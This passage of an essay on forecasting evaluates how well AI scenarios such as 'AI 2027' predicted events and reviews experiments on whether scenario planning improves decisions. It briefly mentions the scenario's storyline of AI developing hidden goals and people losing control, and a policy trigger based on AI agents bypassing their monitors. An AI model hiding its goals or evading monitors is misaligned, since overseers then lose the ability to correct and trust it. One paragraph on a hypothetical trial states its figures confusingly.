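Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is a better test of scenario writing because each year of the scenario builds on the one before. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged them with Arb's scale. The last column gives half credit for ambiguous or partly correct claims.

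| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

(The original table misadds two of its columns. Its counts also imply an average correctness of 1.34 out of 2, slightly below the 1.43 that the evaluation reports.)

Accuracy fell each year, as expected when each step depends on the ones before. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions, which look only a year ahead, and scores 57% when partly correct predictions get half credit. Kokotajlo did better over a longer period, although his list includes easy claims such as the one about hype. Asimov averaged only 0.82 for correctness on Arb's scale, but his predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead.

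The grader of Kokotajlo's predictions spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Another grader could easily have disagreed. The grader considered the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive. In her interview with Kokotajlo, Collier counts the same claim against him because companies did train some bigger models that year.

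Kokotajlo's own review shows how a scenario can predict the right result for the wrong reason. He expected capable AI agents in 2025, and they arrived. He thought companwould produce them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies used coding, mathematics and web research. An AI that played Diplomacy well had appeared in 2022, three years earlier than in his scenario, and contributed little to the 2025 agents. A list of claims would record one hit and one miss, but the miss would have mattered more to someone who had used the scenario to decide which research to watch.

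His worst errors were the storyline about propaganda and a forecast that new factories would start to ease the chip shortage in 2024. He was also too cautious in places. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

One accurate scenario is weak evidence for the method. People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay partly because it proved accurate, and nobody has collected that year's forgotten scenarios to see how many proved wrong. If twenty people had accepted his challenge to write rival scenarios, we could tell whether he was skilled or lucky.

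### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

*AI 2027*'s authors graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described, and that most of its other predictions were on schedule.

For a quantity that grows, the pace is the time the scenario took to reach a value divided by the time it took in reality. For example, the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was roughly 40% of the scenario's.

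The authors then used the overall pace to re-date the rest of the story. If reality moves at a fraction *p* of the scenario's pace, an event set *m* months after publication should happen after *m*/*p* months. In the story, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table shows the results for other paces.

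| Pace | Rise begins | Rise ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Late 2027 (32 months) | Mid-2029 (49 months) |
| 75% | August 2027 (28 months) | Late 2028 (43 months) |
| 90% | March 2027 (23 months) | Spring 2028 (36 months) |

This assumes that the pace stays the same. The AI Futures Project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Correcting for that moves the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But AI could speed up its own development more than the forecasters allowed for, and their November revision moved in that direction.

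The 65% also depends on how the authors combined 15 separate measurements, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. To see why the methods differ, suppose the seven computing measurements are exactly on schedule and eight others, two in each of four categories, are at half pace. The plain average is 73%, but the average of the five categories is 60%. The authors' choice is sensible because they were less sure about what AI would do with more computing power than about whether companies would buy it, but it moves the end of the rise by several months.

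Single measurements were just as sensitive:

- **Time horizons.** The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the expected pace compared with one run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 66% compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **Coding tests.** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%.
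- **Revenue and valuation.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The authors put valuation at 44% of the expected pace, but one of them later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that it was back on trend. Valuations jump when investors agree a new deal, so their pace depends heavily on the day of the measurement.
- **Research speed-up.** AI's contribution to software research was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start. If they first thought AI made researchers 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and later decided on 1.1, a real rise to 1.3 by December would look like no progress against the old figure.

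Among the less measurable claims, the authors were right that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that programmers would benefit most. They overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, which the story puts at three to nine months and they now put at no more than two. They also acknowledge that some of their correct predictions were easy. For example, their account of how developers train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

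By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, a figure Todd cites in calling the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. They had also dropped some older claims, including the coding-test prediction that had been far off and the claims about computing power in late 2025, most of which had proved accurate. The two grades therefore cover somewhat different sets of claims, so the rise from 65% does not by itself show that AI sped up.

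### What outsiders made of it

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed more cautious dates to the original AI 2027 project. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) described "an unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events. Anthropic's Mythos model became a capable hacker as a by-product of learning to code, as the fictional Agent-1 does, and Anthropic restricted access to it, as OpenBrain does with a later model. FutureSearch moved its median date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. This change is modest given the strong wording, but it is probably the right size, because a list of parallels leaves out the parts of the story that did not match events.

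Some of the parallels also hold only on a generous reading. In the story, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in the Pentagon's decision to declare an entire company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. A grader with fixed criteria would have to mark the prediction wrong or not yet due. FutureSearch does note one clear mismatch with China, which plays a large part in the story but had done little that was visible.

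An independent online tracker that attempts a full count of the scenario's claims rated 53 of them in the spring of 2026: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure is that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The same verdicts give 61% if we leave out the untestable claims, and 87% if we also leave out the "emerging" ones. The ten claims rated "on track" could still fail.

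The tracker also showed that dangers were arriving ahead of general capabilities. Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws about a year before the story's AI reached a similar level, while scores on coding tests lagged behind the story. This breakdown is more useful to a planner than any overall percentage, because a single figure would have implied that everything in the story was late, including the hacking.

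By September, revenue was also higher than in the scenario. According to Todd, *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year at that point, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

None of these grades covers the most disputed part of *AI 2027*, in which AI develops hidden goals and people lose control. Kokotajlo told Collier that readers should give his record some weight, but also pointed out that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than the earlier essay did. A good record of forecasting revenue and coding is some evidence that the authors understand how AI develops, but much weaker evidence about what a superhuman AI would want.

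### Errors of caution

Many recent forecasts of AI were too low, although people who review such forecasts usually look for hype. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

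The biggest miss was on the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answer from 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a tenth gave 10% or less.

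A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Fortune, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

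For the 2040 question, this gives the median expert a Brier score of 0.16. An expert who answered 30% gets 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

Experts had reasons for their low answers. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in the 15 years to 2040 is about 45%. An expert who gave AI a two-in-three chance of contributing substantially to that solution would have arrived at 30%. Others argued that AI could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts that such problems require. The calculation based on the past rate was sound, but it assumed that the rate would continue. A simple baseline is useful for judging forecasts afterwards, but it can be a poor forecast when the process behind it changes.

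Some of the low answers for 2027 and 2030 partly reflect the prize's rules, not just expectations about AI. LEAP notes that the rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several experts thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. The two-year rule cannot explain the low answers for 2040.

Other groups predicted even later dates. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a harder standard. It requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so the question could stay open for years after the mathematics is finished. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

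One surprise does not prove a forecaster wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the same panel also underestimated how quickly AI would take on longer software tasks, so bad luck is not a convincing explanation. Overly cautious forecasts can also leave institutions unprepared. An agency that expected no such results until the 2040s would have had no plan for AI that finds new attacks on encryption.

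### Scoring a set of stories without odds

A grader can compare the pace of real events with *AI 2027* because it lays out one path. The Centre for Future Generations gave its five scenarios no likelihoods and chose them for diversity as well as plausibility. "Plateau" will look prescient if AI stalls, and "Take-off" will if AI advances rapidly, but neither outcome could show that the Centre was wrong, because it has not forecast either.

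A grader can check a set of scenarios for coverage, meaning whether the real outcome falls within the set's range. At the end of 2025 the best score on RE-Bench was 1.13, and the Centre's fastest scenario had put it at 1.21. The result was within the range, but near the fast end. Officials who had treated the middle of the range as the safe assumption would have planned for slower progress than occurred.

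When something important happens that none of the scenarios allowed for, the team can go back and find out whether it missed a driver or wrongly excluded a combination. The team learns much less when a scenario does cover what happened, because it can always widen the range of its scenarios. For example, the four quadrants of a two-by-two grid cover every possible future along their axes, so one of them is bound to be right.

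A scenario set that covers what happened is more impressive if it ruled out more possibilities. By the earlier reconstruction, the Centre's rules kept 210 of 512 combinations, so a combination picked at random would have a 41% chance of being among those kept. If the Centre's ten published endings each stood for one combination, the chance of matching one would be 2%. Real futures are not random picks, but a grader can use such figures to see how much a set risked by excluding possibilities.

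Coverage also doesn't measure whether the team gave each story the right amount of attention. A set with one story of rapid progress and four of slow progress covers a rapid future as well as a set with four rapid and one slow, but the two would leave officials with very different impressions.

A scenario set is easier to grade if it includes probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) describes three speeds of progress over the next 36 months, and gives "Plateau" a 5% chance and "Continued Pace" 50%. In 2029 a grader will be able to calculate a Brier score for each scenario, but a single result will be weak evidence of whether 5% was the right probability. Graders would need dozens of such sets to check whether scenarios given a 50% chance happen about half the time. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses,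 and scenario sets published without probabilities don't reduce that shortage.

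## Whether scenarios improve decisions

Many futurists judge a scenario by its use, because one that turns out wrong can still lead someone to a better decision. An accurate scenario may also change nothing, as at Shell, where planners foresaw a steep rise in the oil price but most of the company's decision centres did not act on the 1972 scenarios. These futurists say less about whether using scenarios does any good. Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most writing on the subject explains how to plan with scenarios and asserts that this works, but rarely offers evidence that a particular step leads to a particular result.

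### Five criteria and their conflicts

A common list has five criteria. Teams usually apply them by eye, but they could measure each one.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The future could happen. | The share of outside experts who consider some step impossible |
| Consistency | The parts fit together. | The number of contradictions that a fresh reader finds |
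| Difference | The stories in a set are distinct. | The number of drivers on which each pair of stories differs |
| Relevance | The story bears on the user's decision. | How often the best option changes from one story to another |
| Challenge | The story questions what users assume. | How far users' written expectations move after they read it |

A set of scenarios can do well on one measure and badly on another. Polyscene returns only stories with different end states, but an education ministry might choose the same courses in all of them. Requiring consistency can also make scenarios less challenging, because a team may reject a combination as inconsistent when it is only unfamiliar, such as a treaty between two countries that are still racing each other.

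Plausibility and challenge are the hardest to reconcile. Teams using intuitive logics look for outcomes that are extreme "yet still plausible", believing that this stretches their thinking further than asking what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this theory in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and Covid deaths in England, then gave a high and a low figure for a date in 2022. The researchers asked some for "probable" figures, some for "plausible" ones and the rest for "surprising" ones.

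The median house price at the time was about £264,000. The gap between the high and low estimates averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For Covid deaths, "plausible" and "probable" produced no reliable difference. A team that wants to challenge its assumptions might therefore do better to ask for surprises first and check their plausibility afterwards. But the experiment measured only how extreme the answers were, not their quality, and absurd answers would also widen the range.

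### Experiments on judgement

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. Two had conflicting results on confidence. Paul Schoemaker's business students (1993) gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure, but Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students became more confident. The third, Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), compared scenarios with traditional planning tools among 252 graduate management students. Scenarios made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved the quality of their decisions, but according to Phadnis and colleagues the students rated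 that quality themselves.

Schoemaker thought scenarios made good use of the conjunction fallacy by getting people who were too sure of one future to consider others. But Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that neither Phadnis's team nor their own could reproduce his result. They call experiments on scenario planning "extremely rare".

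Phadnis's team asked executives and officials at three American transport agencies to judge investments in roads, ports and railways over the next 30 years. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after spending a day with three or four scenarios. At a seaport, about 70% of 285 judgements changed in some way, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

Some of the best evidence that scenarios change professional judgement comes from a study at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure before and after using scenarios. The share of choices that committed money to specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share that went to the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%. However, the study could not include a control group because the agencies involved wanted every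 expert's advice, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the charts missed it by an average of 17 units. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case story missed it by an average of 23 or 24, and their production plans were further from the best possible ones. They seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest figure and discounted the other. Students who read the stories were also still overconfident.

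This was a hard test for scenarios because nothing about the products was really changing. An official can still make the same mistake with AI by reading one surprising benchmark result alongside a story of rapid progress and thinking that each confirms the other.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game that players could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had been very successful, which is often when a company most needs help. Because the game rewarded switching, it doesn't show whether scenarios help people recognise when they should keep their current strategy.

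Evidence that scenarios improve the performance of whole organisations is weaker. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but point out that stronger companies may be more likely to plan this way. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of attempts to evaluate scenarios, ended by setting out where researchers still needed more evidence.

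None of these experiments concerned AI. Computing researchers do use scenarios about AI, but mostly for purposes other than choosing between strategies. Barnett and colleagues identified five aims in the papers they reviewed, nearly half of which came from three conferences on design and on how people use computers. The aims were to learn what people need and value, help marginalised groups imagine technological futures, provoke ethical reflection, anticipate threats, and explore a technology's effects before its launch. A study can meet any of these aims without showing that anyone later made a better decision.

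### Three policies in four futures

A planner uses scenarios in a decision by asking how each available policy would turn out in each future. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis recommends building the futures from "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine which policies would work. Two examples are the date of transformative AI and the difficulty of making it safe. Three possible values for each would give nine futures, few enough to reason through one by one.

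Larger sets of scenarios are much harder to handle. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied whether European competition law would remain enforceable, using parameters with 486 combinations, so they examined the parameters separately. A planner who does this can miss how two parameters combine. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive late when considering only dates, but early if it is easy to control.

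The next table reduces the problem to two dates and two levels of difficulty. "Invest" means funding AI research without new rules, "Licence" means requiring safety tests before release, and "Cap" means banning training runs above a fixed size. The scores are invented and run from 0 (disaster) to 100 (the best result).

| Policy | Early, controllable | Early, hard to control | Late, controllable | Late, hard to control | Worst score | Greatest regret | Average |
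|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 45 | **57.5** |
| Licence | 70 | 30 | 65 | 55 | 30 | **30** | 55 |
| Cap | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 | **40** | 60 | 42.5 |

Each rule for choosing picks a different policy:

- **Worst case:** The planner chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest, which is Cap.
- **Greatest regret:** Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. If AI arrives early and is controllable, Cap gets 40 when Invest would have got 100, a regret of 60. Licence never falls more than 30 points behind.
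- **Expected value:** The planner multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds the results. If all four are equally likely, Invest wins narrowly.

The result of the worst-case rule depends heavily on who chose the scenarios. If the team had left out the future in which AI arrives early and is hard to control, the rule would have led to Licence instead of Cap. The rule also gives an unlikely danger as much weight as a likely one.

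The regret rule's recommendation depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a government takeover of all AI companies, which scores 95 if AI is early and hard to control and 0 otherwise. None of the three rules would recommend the takeover, but adding it raises Licence's greatest regret to 65. Cap's stays at 60, so the regret rule now recommends Cap.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. If the other three futures stay equally likely, Invest is best when the chance of early, hard-to-control AI is below about 31%. Licence is best from there to about 59%, and Cap is best above that.

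The way information is presented can push people towards one of these rules. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to manage a fishery with a computer tool that presented the future either as forecasts or as scenarios. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies, which perform well across the range of futures, significantly more often. This was largely because it paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether that was an improvement depends on what the manager wants. Someone who can survive a few bad years may prefer the strategy with the best average result, while a village with no other income may not. Sarma and colleagues likewise note that two people who accept identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently because their values and tolerance for risk differ.

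A planner can also start with a policy and build scenarios from the conditions under which it fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) examines this method, called scenario discovery. A computer tests the policy in many simulated futures, and statistical software looks for what the failures have in common. Suppose a safety law would take two years to pass. An analyst could run the AI Futures Model thousands of times, pick out the runs in which superintelligence follows the automated coder within two years, and see which assumptions they share. Those assumptions would form a scenario that is relevant to the decision because it describes the conditions under which the law would come too late.

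### Triggers for changing course

Governments can revise their policies, and Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to choose in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. They suggest that anyone who expects AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time.

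Adding a good trigger can improve results more than choosing a better fixed policy. Suppose the government in the table starts with Invest and switches to Cap if a trigger shows that AI is arriving early and is hard to control. Because it acts late, it scores 35 in that future, compared with 45 if it had used Cap from the start. But its average score is about 66 and its greatest regret is 10, both better than under any of the three fixed policies.

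If the trigger also goes off when AI is controllable, and this false alarm reduces the score in that future from 100 to 50, the average falls to about 54 and the greatest regret rises to 50. Licence would then have been better on both measures. RAND's two example triggers would go off in either of the early futures, because they measure how fast AI is advancing, not how well people control it. They are reasonable signals for revising a timeline, but a government that planned to restrict AI would need a second trigger, such as repeated failures to stop AI agents from bypassing their monitors.

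Triggers need precise wording too. Two officials could agree that a review should start when AI "completes projects lasting several weeks" but expect it to start a year apart, because one takes "completes" to mean succeeding 50% of the time and the other 80%. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Early in 2026, the longest were about eight times as long for 50% success as for 80%. That gap is three doublings, or a year if the horizon doubles every four months.

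The other trigger is hard for outsiders to observe. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to monitor how much of their own research AI does, but acknowledge that a company may not want to be the only one publishing this, for fear of competitors and regulators. They suggest industry agreements or arrangements for sharing the information with government. Even then, half of all research tasks is not the same as half of the working hours, so a company could choose the measure that delays the trigger.

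### Scenarios that change what they describe

Gordon and Helmer had already considered forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves. A scenario can do both, because different readers respond to different parts of it. If AI companies read about the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* and improve their security, the theft may never happen. The scenario would then have been useful, even though a grader would mark its prediction of the theft wrong.

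A story about a race can help cause one. Suppose each of two governments will race to build superintelligence if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other is racing. Both put the chance at 30%, so neither races. A vivid story then raises both estimates to 50%. Both governments start racing, which confirms their fears and makes the story look accurate.

In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. The committee in the story faces the same dilemma, but American politicians worried about Chinese AI long before the scenario was published in April 2025, so the interview is not evidence that it changed his mind. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*,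 for feedback on their RAND report, in which they urge agencies to plan for short timelines among other possibilities.

The evidence that scenarios affect companies' decisions is circumstantial. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos resemble those set by the fictional company OpenBrain in AI 2027, but Mythos's ability to find security flaws was reason enough to impose them. The resemblance could mean that the authors understood how AI companies behave, that someone at Anthropic learned from the story, or both.

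Soon after the scenario appeared, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that its authors had made a frightening future more likely by presenting it as an accurate forecast, which made it seem unavoidable. The authors recommend neither ending, and several of them have since published *AI 2040*, which proposes a way to avoid both.

The seaport study by Phadnis and colleagues gives some support to Huang's concern. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, so the assignment gave no evidence about which future was coming. Across all investments, 47% of the judgements that changed became more favourable and 53% became less favourable. When a group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable. When it found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable. The experts' own votes decided what counted as useful,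 which probably exaggerates the effect. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, about half the overall rate. A single scenario may therefore have most influence on readers who have not yet made up their minds.

The second ending of *AI 2027* is only a partial remedy, because it branches off after the race has begun. Readers who want to know how the two countries might have avoided racing have to look elsewhere, and *AI 2040* came out 15 months later. But leaving out the race would also have been risky, because if the danger is real, officials need to hear of it to prepare. *AI 2027* could have reduced the risk by describing the decisions that might prevent the race in as much detail as those that start it.

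### How to tell whether a scenario helped

Someone who claims that a scenario helped needs to show what people would have done without it. A manager's memory is poor evidence, since people who have just spent a day on an exercise have reason to think it was worthwhile. A dated record is better evidence, with each participant writing down what they would do and why, both before and after the exercise. A year later, an outsider checks whether the organisation acted on the change.

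A comparison group would make the evidence much stronger. Suppose 180 hospitals and water companies want to run an exercise about AI agents that break into their systems. There are only enough facilitators for half of them this year, so a lottery decides who goes first. A year later, inspectors who do not know the order check which organisations can disconnect infected machines without shutting everything down. If 50% of the first group can do it and 30% of those still waiting cannot yet be counted on to do so,

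 the exercise may have done harm, since the other 70% are ready without it. If only 30% of the waiting group are ready, it has probably helped. With 90 organisations in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 20 percentage points.

The organisers should also give some of the waiting group a day of ordinary security training. Otherwise they could not tell whether the story itself helped or whether any day spent on the problem would have helped as much.

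Researchers cannot randomly assign who reads a scenario that is published to everyone at once. They could still look for decisions that depend on a detail specific to the scenario, and for documents in which officials cite it before they decide. If an AI company's board minutes from 2025 showed that the board had rejected a security budget, discussed the theft of the AI system Agent-2 in the scenario AI 2027, and then approved the money, that would be good evidence of influence. To show that the influence was beneficial, researchers would also need evidence that the new defences had stopped an attack the old ones would have let through.
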